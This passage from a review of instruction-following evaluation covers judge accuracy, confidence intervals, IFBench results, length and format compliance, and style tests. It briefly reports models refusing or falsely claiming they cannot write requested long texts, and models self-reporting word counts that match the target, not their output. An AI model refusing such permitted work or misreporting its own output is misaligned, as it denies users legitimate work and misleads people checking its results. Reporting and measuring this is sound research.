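| Plain judge | 347 | 2 | 90% | 57% |
| Judge with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 | 32% | 74% |
| Several judge roles that debate | 117 | 60 | 55% | 78% |
| Separate judgement of each constraint, combined by logic | 81 | 49 | 52% | 84% |
| NSVIF, which adds code for the countable constraints | 23 | 18 | 48% | 95% |

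The optimised prompt made the judge more accurate but far too strict, so improving a prompt can replace one bias with another. The debating roles misjudged more than one output in five, but their estimate came within seven points of the true compliance rate because their wrong passes and wrong failures largely cancelled out. Those errors might not cancel out on another set of outputs.

NSVIF, Su and colleagues' verifier, first has a language model list the constraints in the instruction and note how they relate, for instance that one applies only if another does. The model then sorts the constraints by type. For each constraint about a countable or formal feature, it writes a short Python program and runs it on the output, making up to three attempts to repair the program if it crashes. For each constraint about tone or topic, it writes a short prompt and uses it to judge that constraint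 alone. Finally, the logic solver Z3 combines the results into a verdict, and the verifier reports which constraint failed.

In all 23 of the method's false passes, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while sending it to the checker, and the altered text complied. An ordinary program that copies the output unchanged would avoid this. Of the 18 false fails, 12 were wrong judgements of tone or topic. The method also needs a capable model. With the small GPT-4o mini, accuracy was only 60%, partly because it often used code to check topics. To check whether a text was about education, it might just search for the word "education".

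These results come from constraints with fairly clear answers and from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may well count better. The results are also weak evidence of how often a judge would agree with people on whether a passage is funny or flowery. Anyone who needs to know this should have several people rate a sample of the outputs and compare the judge with each of them. If alpha among the raters is 0.31, a judge that often disagrees with one of them may do no worse than another person would.

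A hand-labelled sample also makes it possible to correct the judge's score. Let p be the true compliance rate, f the share of violations that the judge passes, and m the share of compliant outputs that it fails. The judge then reports a rate of

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, so that p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

For the plain GPT-4.1 judge, q is 0.898, f is 0.809 and m is 0.005, and the formula returns the true 48%. But the denominator is only 0.186, so any error in q becomes more than five times as large in the result. Finding a better judge would be wiser. Where code can check a constraint, there is little reason to use a model.

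### How precise a compliance rate is

Suppose eight out of ten outputs comply. The true compliance rate could be 80%, but a model with a rate of 60% or 90% would often produce the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The usual formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly for small samples. For these ten outputs (p̂ = 0.8, n = 10), it gives 55% to 105%.

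The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives the limits

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If eight of ten outputs comply, the interval is 49–94%, or 44–97% with the more conservative exact method. Ten outputs are enough to show whether a model usually or hardly ever complies, but not to tell a 60% compliance rate from a 90% one. If 80 of 100 comply, the interval narrows to 71–87%.

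Finding no violations in a test also doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of its outputs, the probability of seeing no violation in 300 independent outputs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean outputs rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after n clean outputs is about 3/n. A service that produces 10,000 texts a day could pass the 300-output test and still have a hundred violations daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean outputs.

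### Outputs from the same prompt

These formulas assume that the outputs are independent samples of whatever the tester wants to measure. Outputs from one prompt share its wording and subject, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too, as with Lu and colleagues' request for the game of war in Python.

The loss of information has a standard formula. If there are m outputs per prompt, n outputs in all, and a correlation ρ between outputs from the same prompt, the sample is worth about

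n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent outputs. With ten prompts, ten outputs each and ρ = 0.5, the 100 outputs are worth only 18. If ρ is 1, so that each prompt either always works or never does, they are worth ten, one for each prompt. For a fixed budget, more prompts with fewer samples each usually give a better estimate of the overall rate. Repeated samples are still useful for finding out whether a particular prompt fails always or only sometimes.

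The bootstrap is a simple way to account for the variation between prompts. The tester draws prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, keeping all the outputs for each prompt drawn. The tester calculates the compliance rate for this new set, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

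In the invented test with the word "water", 76 of 90 stories across nine prompts met the constraint. Treating the stories as independent gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 91%. Resampling the nine prompts gives a wider interval, about 69% to 95%, mainly because one prompt had only three successes and may be drawn several times or not at all. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow for stories in general, because nine prompts are very few for this method and they cover only three subjects.

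### What passes and failures prove

A score describes how one model performed with particular settings, prompts and a particular method of checking. How well it supports a broader claim depends on the claim. A single story without the letter "t" is enough to show that a model can write one, provided the checker is right and the story is the model's own work. Even a thousand failures would not prove that it can't, because it might succeed with a clearer prompt or room to draft and revise.

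A single violation refutes the claim that a model always keeps to a constraint, but no number of passes can prove it. A high compliance rate is therefore little reassurance to someone who needs a model never to reveal a customer's name. The best a tester can do is state an upper limit on the violation rate and the kinds of prompt it applies to.

Most practical claims, such as "the model usually keeps to word limits", lie somewhere in between. For these, passes and failures count equally, and the main question is whether the test prompts resemble the ones that matter. Claiming that a model cannot keep to a constraint requires much more evidence than a low score. A tester who makes this claim should report which wordings, settings and aids they tried, so that readers can judge how hard they looked for a prompt that works.

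### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

High scores on IFEval don't establish that a model follows instructions in general. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, some with as few as two billion parameters, and GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the prompts in Dong and colleagues' test. But the 25 constraint types had been public since 2023, and developers had begun to build training data from them. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) examined whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only these 25 types.

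Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraint types in seven groups, including counting, ratios, sentences and copying from the prompt. One requires two declarative sentences for every question. The researchers added the constraints to real users' chatbot requests that had been held back from a dataset's public release. People then checked that each constraint suited its request. The final set has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each, and code checks whether responses meet every constraint.

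GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models in early 2025, scored below 50% on IFBench. An eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, satisfied 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints but 35.2% of IFBench's. It satisfied 79.3% of IFEval's keyword constraints but 7.0% of IFBench's constraints about words.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they do well on its constraints without having learned to follow constraints in general. This is plausible, and their training experiments support it, since adding IFEval's constraint types to the training data raised IFEval scores but made less difference to IFBench scores. The gap between the two benchmarks doesn't prove it, though, because the team chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Keeping to a ratio of sentence types is harder than putting a title in brackets, even if both are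 new to the model. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, a test would need new constraints about as hard as the old ones.

Scores on IFBench have risen a good deal since then. Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, published these results in May 2026, from tests by the independent organisation Artificial Analysis:

| Model | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (Reasoning) | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
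| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Reasoning) | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an undated leaderboard, lists Grok 4.3 at its medium setting first with 83.3%, followed by two models at 82.9%. With 300 prompts, that lead amounts to about one prompt, and the 95% interval around each score is roughly four points either way. The order of the leading models is therefore uncertain, as is the order of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The gap of 17 points or more between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models is far too large to be due to chance.

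It also differs from what their general abilities would suggest. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's overall index at the time, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and three points behind GPT-5.5. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that most developers focus their training on coding and tool use, and that progress there rarely improves instruction following. A model's general ranking is a poor guide to how well it will keep to constraints, and anyone choosing a model for that purpose should test it directly.

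### Searching for the boundary

A fixed set of prompts becomes less useful once a model passes nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for prompts that a given model passes about half the time. They apply it to constraints, refusals and flattery of the user.

The method uses the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch set out in a 1960 book on intelligence and attainment tests. It gives every model an ability θ and every prompt a difficulty β, on the same scale, and assumes that

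P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals a prompt's difficulty passes half the time, and a model whose ability is one unit higher passes 73% of the time. A modest sample of outputs can tell these two models apart. On a prompt four units easier, their compliance rates are 98.2% and 99.3%, and it would take thousands of outputs to see the difference.

To build the scale for constraints, Wang and colleagues took 823 writing requests and other tasks, removed their original constraints, and combined each at random with up to three of the 83 constraint types from IFEval and IFBench. Nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters answered 500 of these prompts 40 times each. The team kept the 183 prompts that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and estimated all the difficulties and abilities together. The models' abilities ranged from −1.25 to 0.96.

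A new model then answers prompts from this bank. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next prompt that should be most informative. If the model is stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, a search creates new prompts for it by varying the request, the number of constraints and the constraints themselves. The search scores each prompt by 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|, which is highest when the pass rate p̂ is one half, and uses the elements of high-scoring prompts more often. The nine reference models also answer the new prompts, which places these prompts on the existing scale.

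Wang and colleagues tried this on five further models. On the full bank, phi-4 had an ability of −0.83, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version of the same size that reasons before it answers, had 0.37. These abilities correspond to compliance rates of 30% and 59% on a prompt of difficulty 0. Falcon-H1R-7B scored 1.38, above the reference range, so the search produced prompts for it, 49 of which were usable. With these included, its estimated ability rose to 1.76. The quick estimates from selected prompts were rougher. The estimate for granite-4.1-8b was 0.06, half a unit below its result on the full bank.

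The search found harder prompts for stronger models. Across separate runs on the nine reference models, the average difficulty of the prompts it found had a rank correlation of 0.967 with the models' abilities. But the Rasch model predicted pass rates on individual prompts only loosely. Its typical error was 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model, while chance variation in 40 trials accounts for about 8. A single ability score is probably too coarse, because a model may be good at formatting and bad at counting. All the models were fairly small, so it is unclear how well the search would work on the strongest ones.

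The pass rate on the prompts that the search finds is close to 50% by design, for both strong and weak models, so it can't be used to estimate how often users will see a failure. That estimate requires prompts that resemble what people ask for.

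## Length and format

Code can check most structural constraints, but models that write fluent essays often miss a requested length. The oldest results come from a 2022 model and are now outdated, but they provide a baseline for judging what has changed.

### The 2023 baseline

Lu and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 for five, ten or twenty words, sentences or paragraphs. It missed the requested number 46% of the time for five, 78% for ten and every time for twenty. These rates pool the three units, so they don't show whether words were harder than paragraphs. Many outputs came close, so the number in the prompt did influence the length. Smaller versions of the model did slightly worse, and changing the temperature made little difference.

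The 1,024-token limit on each output may have caused some of the failures at twenty paragraphs. It allows about 51 tokens, or roughly 40 words, per paragraph, so a model that writes paragraphs of ordinary length would reach the limit before finishing. The limit does not explain failures at twenty words or twenty sentences.

Adjectives controlled length better than numbers did, but only loosely. Prompts with "long", "detailed" or "in-depth" usually produced more sentences than prompts with "short", "brief" or "concise". But the texts for "long" varied so much that about 20% of them overlapped in length with the texts for "short". It's debatable whether this counts as failure, since "long" has no agreed length. Lu and colleagues compared the lengths that opposite adjectives produced, which at least avoids an arbitrary cut-off.

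How well the model followed a format depended on the type of document. Emails had the right layout regardless of the recipient, although one in ten lacked a signature. Code was properly formatted about 80% of the time, excluding the card game, which the model described instead of programming. Academic papers rarely had even the few sections that the test required. Lu and colleagues suspect the difference arises because text on the web often labels emails and code as such, while a paper hardly ever has "academic paper" in its title. They did not test this explanation.

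### Twenty-six models and ten lengths

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2025) is a much larger test of length alone. It contains 360 requests, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 documents to summarise. It leaves out questions with a natural length, such as yes-or-no questions, because asking for 2,000 words in reply would make no sense.

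Zhang and colleagues combined each of 360 requests with each of ten length targets (16, 32, 64 and so on, doubling up to 8,192) and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 prompts. The checker counted words in English and characters in Chinese. Every model could write up to 65,536 tokens, or its own maximum if that was lower.

They used two measures. Length deviation is the size of the miss as a share of the target:

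LD = (output length − target length) / target length

Averages of LD can mislead, because a text that is 30% too long and one that is 30% too short cancel out, and one enormous text can outweigh many good ones. The length score avoids both problems by turning each deviation into a number between 0 and 100. For "equal to" it is

LS = 100 · exp(5 · LD) if the text is too short, and
LS = 100 · exp(−2 · LD) if it is too long or exactly right.

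If the target is 1,024 words, a text of 700 words is 324 short, so LD = −324/1,024 = −0.316 and LS = 100 · exp(−1.58), or about 21. A text of 1,348 words is 324 over, so LD = 0.316 and LS = 100 · exp(−0.63), or about 53. The longer text scores about two and a half times as high, even though both miss the target by the same number of words.

Zhang and colleagues justify the harsher penalty for short texts by saying that a user can delete surplus text but can't as easily add what is missing. That is reasonable for a report with an extra paragraph, but wrong for a form that cuts off everything after 100 words. It's doubtful for a story, where shortening it means rewriting the ending. A model can also raise its score by aiming over the target. Suppose its texts miss the length it aims for by 10% of the target, half of them above and half below. If it aims at the target, the short texts score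 61 and the long ones 82, an average of 71. If it aims 10% over, half of its texts are exactly right and half are 20% too long, and the average rises to 84.

A length score is not a compliance rate, although *LARFT* (2026), which proposes a way of training models on length, describes it as the percentage of responses within an acceptable deviation. A text of 1,034 words scores 98 for a target of 1,024, and a checker for "exactly 1,024 words" would fail it. Other benchmarks also use other curves. For LongBench, a set of long writing tasks, *LARFT* gives a formula with target x and output y:

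The score S compares a text's length, y, with the requested length, x. If the text is too long, S = 100 · (1 − (y/x − 1)/3). If it is too short, S = 100 · (1 − (x/y − 1)/2). S is never less than 0.

The 700-word text scores 77 on this formula and the 1,348-word text scores 89, compared with 21 and 53 on LIFEBench. The unit of length can also differ. *Length Value Model* (2026) repeats LIFEBench with targets in tokens, since tokens determine the cost of generating a text, and warns that its scores aren't comparable with the original ones. Readers therefore need to know the formula and the unit to interpret a length score.

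### What LIFEBench found

| Model | Average miss, "equal to" | Score, "equal to" | Score, "at most" | Score, "at least" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 33% | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 23% | 48.7 | 99.9 | 89.3 |
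| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 26.7 | 85.9 | 63.0 |

For exact targets, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. If every text missed its target by the same percentage, a score of 60 would mean texts about 10% too short or 26% too long. The score and the average miss can rank models differently. Doubao 1.5 Pro had a smaller average miss than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (23% against 33%) but a much lower score. A few texts at several times the target length can greatly raise a model's average miss, but each can lower the score on its prompt by at most 100 points. Texts that are too short also lose points faster than texts that are too long.

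Upper limits were far easier, and 19 models scored above 90 on them. But a model that tends to stop early can keep to a maximum without any control over its length. GPT-4o's scores of 97.0 for "at most" and 72.6 for "at least" fit this pattern. Only six models scored above 90 for "at least".

The scores also fell as the targets grew. For targets of 128 words or fewer, o3-mini stayed above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70. Between 256 and 2,048 words, o3-mini stayed above 70, but Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 81 to 37. At 4,096 and 8,192 words, no model consistently scored above 40.

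Scores also varied with the request. Nineteen of the 26 models scored lowest on summaries, perhaps because the source documents were 10,000 to 15,000 words long. To test this, Zhang and colleagues cut some of the documents to different lengths and asked for a continuation instead of a summary. With the longer inputs, 21 models scored lower, by up to 13.6 points. Nearly all models did worse in Chinese than in English, and most of them tended to write too much in Chinese.

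Zhang and colleagues conclude that models which reason before they answer follow length instructions best, but their results only partly support this. They tested five models both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, scores changed by +5.9 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), +5.6 (Qwen3-235B), +1.9 (Doubao 1.5 Pro), +0.2 (Qwen3-32B) and −4.4 (Gemini 2.0 Flash). The claim rests largely on o3-mini, which has no version without reasoning for comparison.

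Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text shows how reasoning can help with length constraints. The model writes a draft, counts the words one by one, and revises the draft if the count is wrong. This takes little space for a 16-word answer, though it doesn't always work. For an 8,192-word answer, the model would have to draft and count the whole text before answering, and the procedure failed.

### Very long texts

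Zhang and colleagues also asked models for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as a model's token limit allowed if that was less. They used 320 prompts and removed outputs that only repeated themselves. Even in the longest tenth of each model's outputs, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the required length. Apart from Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen models, the models that fell short stopped well before their token limits, so the limits can't explain their shortfall.

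Some models ended early, while others refused or claimed they couldn't write that much. Such responses became much more common at requested lengths above 4,096 words, and made up more than 10% of outputs on average at 8,192 words. Zhang and colleagues also found refusals in a base model, which has not been trained to decline requests, so that training may not fully explain them.

Measuring how much length varies between runs of the same prompt requires several outputs. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled five per prompt in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*. In one task, the models had to write a story in 100 sections, and the reported accuracy figures imply a target of about 20,000 words. GPT-4o mini averaged seven sections and 959 words, with a standard deviation of 326 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged two sections and 176 words, with a standard deviation of only 3 words.

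Claude's lengths were thus extremely consistent but far from the target. He and colleagues call this "pseudo-stability", which is a good reason to report the spread of lengths only together with their average distance from the target. Their study appeared in May 2026, but most of the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence of how the newest models would respond to the same prompt.

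### Asking models for their own word counts

To find out why models miss their targets, Zhang and colleagues had each model end its text with a word count, then compared that count with the actual length. Models tended to exceed short limits and undercount their words, and to fall short of long limits and overcount them. In both cases, the reported count was closer to the target than the actual length was. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported the requested number almost regardless of how much it had written.

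Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't recognise how much they have written. The experiment clearly shows that the word count a model reports is useless as a check on its own output, but it's weaker evidence about what happens while the model is writing. The requested number is in the prompt, and a text that ends with a word count usually states the right one, so the model is likely to repeat the target whatever it has computed internally. It could well keep a usable count and still report the wrong number.

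### Why exact length is hard

A word can take one token or several, so the number of tokens a model has written doesn't determine the number of words. The model also has no running word counter, so before every token it has to work out its position again from the text so far. It also has to bring the text to a close at the required length, which takes some planning.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves a smaller problem of this kind, predicting where lines break in text of a fixed width. Much of models' training text has such lines, as in old emails and source code. The researchers broke ordinary prose into lines at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Nothing in the text stated the width, but by the third line the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

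Tracing a language model's internal activity showed that the model estimates how far along the line it is, compares this with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit.

The model counts the characters since the last line break using attention heads, the components that let it draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. Several heads in the first layers attend to the last line break. Each in effect multiplies the number of tokens since the break by four, which is about the average number of characters in a token, and then corrects the result if the tokens were unusually long or short. The sum of these estimates is accurate, although no single head's estimate is. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

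The resulting count is still approximate. Different patterns of activity represent overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widen as the count rises. A simple classifier that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from the model's activity was typically off by five characters.

Other heads compare this count with the line width, which the model infers from earlier line breaks. They respond when the count is slightly below the width, near the end of the line. One of these heads alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads respond most strongly at different distances, and together they give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

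Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. In one test prompt, the line was 42 characters long and the limit was 50. The next word, "aluminum." with its space, needed ten characters, and the model predicted a line break. The researchers could change this prediction by replacing the activity that represented 42 with the activity for other counts, which is strong evidence that the model uses the count rather than only representing it.

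They also inserted "@@" into the prose, a string that marks a point where a line might begin in records of changes to computer code. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

Claude 3.5 Haiku can thus keep a running count, at least over short distances. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up that compares open models on the same task, reports that model size is not the deciding factor. But breaking lines is much easier than writing a text of 500 words. Every earlier line is an example of the right length, the count restarts after each break, and the model has to look only one word ahead. A word target appears only once, in the prompt, and the model has to keep counting to the end of the text. If models track words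 in the same blurred way, their misses should be small on short texts and large on long ones. The LIFEBench results fit this pattern, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism causes them.

A model also has to look more than one word ahead to end a text well. When asked for a five-word answer in one of the awkward wordings that Zhan and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini wrote "The capital of France is Paris." It had used all five words by "is", before giving the answer. "Paris is the French capital" would have complied, but the model would have had to choose that sentence before writing its first word.

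An experiment on revising drafts suggests that counting is only part of the difficulty. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave ten small and medium-sized open models a finished draft, its exact word count, the target, and the number of words to add or delete. The models no longer had to count the draft, though they still had to keep track of their changes. Many missed the target by a wide margin. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for requests ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20. The larger Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too many words or added too few. Gemma 2 9B, much smaller than both, came fairly close whether adding or deleting words.

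### Length limits in 2026

Even good models still struggle to hit an exact word count when they have to write the text in one go. In the main run of Zhan and colleagues' June 2026 test, with the plain wording, Claude Opus 4.8 hit the exact count 82.3% of the time, GPT-5.5 (without reasoning) 62.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.3% and Mistral Small 24.7%. Across the 11 models in the main analysis, the texts that failed were off by only about 1.4 words on average.

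That is why a small tolerance makes a large difference. When the same study accepted 8 to 12 words instead of exactly ten, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in all 300 outputs, and GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, went from 53.7% to 97.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 still complied in only 73.7%. Most uses don't require an exact word count, so a test that accepts a range is closer to what users want.

The misses are larger with longer texts. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reports that passages from three fast, inexpensive models missed the requested word count by an average of 7.5% (grok-4.1-fast), 8.1% (gpt-5-mini) and 11.9% (gemini-3-flash). On a 500-word passage, 8% is 40 words. First drafts were presumably further off than these figures, because the system retried when the length was too far off and needed about two attempts per passage.

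Older and smaller models overshoot even when given a length range. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked seven models that can read images for short critiques. Without a stated length, the models wrote 240 to 397 words on average, while people wrote 54. When told to write 30 to 60 words, the models averaged between 47.6 and 117.7, so the instruction shortened the critiques a great deal, but some models still wrote about twice the maximum.

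The true overshoot was even larger, because the output was also capped at 200 tokens. This cap cut off 92% of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B's critiques in mid-sentence. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and answers, contains a more extreme case, in which the prompts set a limit of 15 tokens and a cap cut every output off at 20. Of 91,720 outputs, 99.0% exceeded 15 tokens, and the average was 19.8. Almost every output must have reached the cap, so the answers' uncapped lengths are unknown. Tokens are also an odd unit for a length request, because token boundaries aren't visible to a model the way word boundaries are to a reader. Before trusting a set of lengths, a tester should check how many outputs end at the cap.

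The strongest models can hit an exact length if they get several attempts and precise feedback. In their main experiment, from September 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested 19 models on 480 texts with an exact word count and some required phrases. After each failure, a checker reported the current length, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrase. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 99.6% of the texts, Claude Opus 5 on 99.0% and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 96.2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 70.1% and Qwen3.7 Plus 43.0%, both below the 79.4% of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. These rates are for the whole procedure, and a first draft would comply less often.

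There is evidence that an upper limit strongly affects how much GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in these studies, writes, but they report no compliance rate for it. *MA-Bench* (2026) asks models to write planning briefs of at most 3,000 words and scores their content. Without the limit in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's briefs were three times as long. If the model had been using most of its 3,000 words, it now wrote some 8,000 or 9,000 in one go, about as many as LIFEBench's longest target. Writing at that length no longer seems to be the obstacle it was in 2025, but this result doesn't show whether the model could stop at 8,192 words on request.

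In the same experiment, GPT-6 Astra's content score rose from 0.485 to 0.562 without the length limit, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.370 to 0.493. Across models, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.70 without the limit and 0.26 with it. Longer briefs had room for more of the points that earned marks. A model that exceeds a word limit can therefore look better than one that stays within it, unless the test also scores length or cuts off the excess text.

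### Format in 2026

Current models have little trouble with the general look of a document, but they can still fail to follow a strict format. Zhan and colleagues tested whether models would return JSON with certain fields and nothing else. When the instruction was worded plainly, DeepSeek Chat complied 70.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small never did.

The checker rejected almost all of the failed outputs because it could not read the complete output as JSON, not because the fields were wrong, so this result can't mean that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is unable to write JSON. A single line of introduction is enough to cause such a failure, as is a code fence, the pair of Markdown markers that chat models often put around code so that it displays properly. A habit of adding code fences would explain why some models failed every time, which is rare when a model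 really lacks the ability.

If a prompt asks for only JSON and the model wraps it in a code fence, how much this matters depends on where the output goes. A person reading it in a chat window would hardly notice the fence, but a program that passes the text straight to a JSON parser would crash. Strict and loose scores can separate the two cases, provided the loose score ignores any fence and surrounding text. If only the loose score is high, the model gets the format right but doesn't follow the instruction to output nothing else.

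## Style, tone, genre and reading level

Results on style depend heavily on who or what judged the text. Studies have used paid raters, professional writers, model judges and numerical measures of similarity, and these can score the same text differently.

### What the 2022 model could write

Lu and colleagues' paid raters scored text-davinci-002 as follows, on their scale from −2 to 2.

| Requested style | Mean rating |
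|---|---|
| Inspirational tone | 1.77 |
| Optimistic tone | 1.58 |
| Dystopian genre | 1.57 |
| Tragedy plot | 1.36 |
| Angry mood | 0.72 |
| Historical fiction | 0.70 |
| Ironic tone | 0.23 |
| Humorous tone | −0.11 |
| Comedy plot | −0.23 |
| Satirical tone | −0.80 |

The figures for inspirational, ironic and satirical tone each come from a single prompt about love, while the other figures are averages over five or six prompts. The model handled earnest feeling and grim settings well but humor badly.

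Lu and colleagues describe three patterns in these results. The first is that success depended on the combination of style and subject. Functional passages about writing a paper scored 1.67, but those about sunsets scored only 0.27. In one of the sunset passages, the model kept returning to how beautiful the colours were.

Second, the model often wrote about a style instead of producing it. Asked for a humorous passage about love, it remarked that love is sometimes "downright hilarious" and recommended laughter to couples, without making a joke. Asked for a comedy plot, it wrote about two lovers who both secretly want to be comedians. Asked to make the reader angry, it calmly explained that love can make people angry. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model did this when it could not produce the style.

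Merely describing a feeling probably does less harm in some styles than in others. One passage meant to make the reader sad also just explains that heartbreak is painful, yet the sad mood averaged 1.12 overall. Humour may have done so badly partly because a description of laughter is rarely funny, whereas a description of grief can be sad, though nobody has tested this.

The third pattern is that the difficulty raters expected was only weakly related to the model's scores. Before reading each output, the raters judged from 1 to 10 how hard its prompt would be to answer. They thought a comedy plot was easy, for example, and a dystopian story hard. The rank correlation between these judgements and the model's scores was −0.15, so perceived difficulty accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ranks. Noise in both sets of ratings would have weakened any real relationship, but a tester can't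 rely on intuition to predict which prompts a model will fail.

Lu and colleagues also gave seven style prompts to three other models. The mean scores were −0.94 for OPT, −1.01 for GLM and −1.41 for BLOOM, compared with 0.77 for text-davinci-002. These scores are weak evidence of how well those three models handle style, because more than half of each one's outputs were degenerate and automatically received −2. If the reported shares apply to these seven prompts, the remaining outputs averaged about 0.3 for OPT and GLM and about 0 for BLOOM. The three models' outputs were also limited to 128 to 256 tokens, much less than text-davinci-002's.

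### Did the model link styles to subjects?

Lu and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 relied on spurious correlations between style and subject. For example, it may have learned to write floridly about sunsets without learning to apply that style to other subjects. They did not test this explanation, but their scores allow a rough check. If these correlations determined how well the model followed style prompts, plain styles should score worst on sunsets, the subject most associated with flowery prose, and ornate styles should score worst on writing a paper.

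| Request | Sunsets | Strawberries | Writing a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Functional passage" | 0.27 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| "Passage with a functional writing style" | 0.40 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| "Prosaic passage" | 0.07 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| "Flowery passage" | 1.03 | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| "Passage with a flowery writing style" | 1.27 | 0.97 | −0.13 |
| "Ornate passage" | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| "Poetic passage" | 1.77 | 1.10 | 1.33 |

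The plain styles fit the prediction well, but most of the ornate ones don't, since three of the four ornate requests scored higher for writing a paper than for strawberries. The exception is "a flowery writing style", which scored −0.13 for writing a paper, although "flowery passage" scored 1.03 for the same subject. These two requests mean the same thing, so changing the wording affected the score about as much as changing the subject did for the functional passages.

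Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. Lu and colleagues give a margin for each score and call it the standard error, but a standard error of 0.92 over ten outputs would require a wider spread than the scale allows. The margins must be standard deviations, so the true standard errors are about a third as large. The gap between the two flowery requests is then about 3.5 standard errors, and the gap between functional passages about sunsets and strawberries is about five.

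Some of the reported pairings are based on a single wording of the prompt. Lu and colleagues write that the model can't tell an "Overcoming the Monster" story about lovers but can tell one about cats. The base prompt scored 0.37 for lovers and 0.70 for cats, a difference that chance could easily produce. The second wording for lovers scored 1.00.

So the subject affected some styles, but the cause is still unknown. Without control prompts, it's unclear whether the instruction "functional" failed for sunsets or made very flowery prose somewhat plainer. Testing the explanation would require counting how often each style and subject occur together in the training text and checking whether those counts predict the scores.

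Later models probably do not depend wholly on such links. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) had three models with about 13 to 14 billion parameters answer 300,000 questions from internet forums. Each prompt combined a question with one to ten of 1,010 style instructions, such as "use humor to engage" or "use kindergarten-level language". Kim and Jurgens then represented the style of each answer as a list of numbers, called a style embedding. In a plot of part of the data, answers clustered by style instruction even though the questions varied.

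The models could therefore carry a style across many subjects. But the embedding model had learned to group texts by author, which tends to make it less sensitive to subject. A few of the instructions, such as writing in capitals, are also easy to follow on any subject. The plot doesn't show how often readers would have found the humorous answers funny.

### Plain requests for a style in 2026

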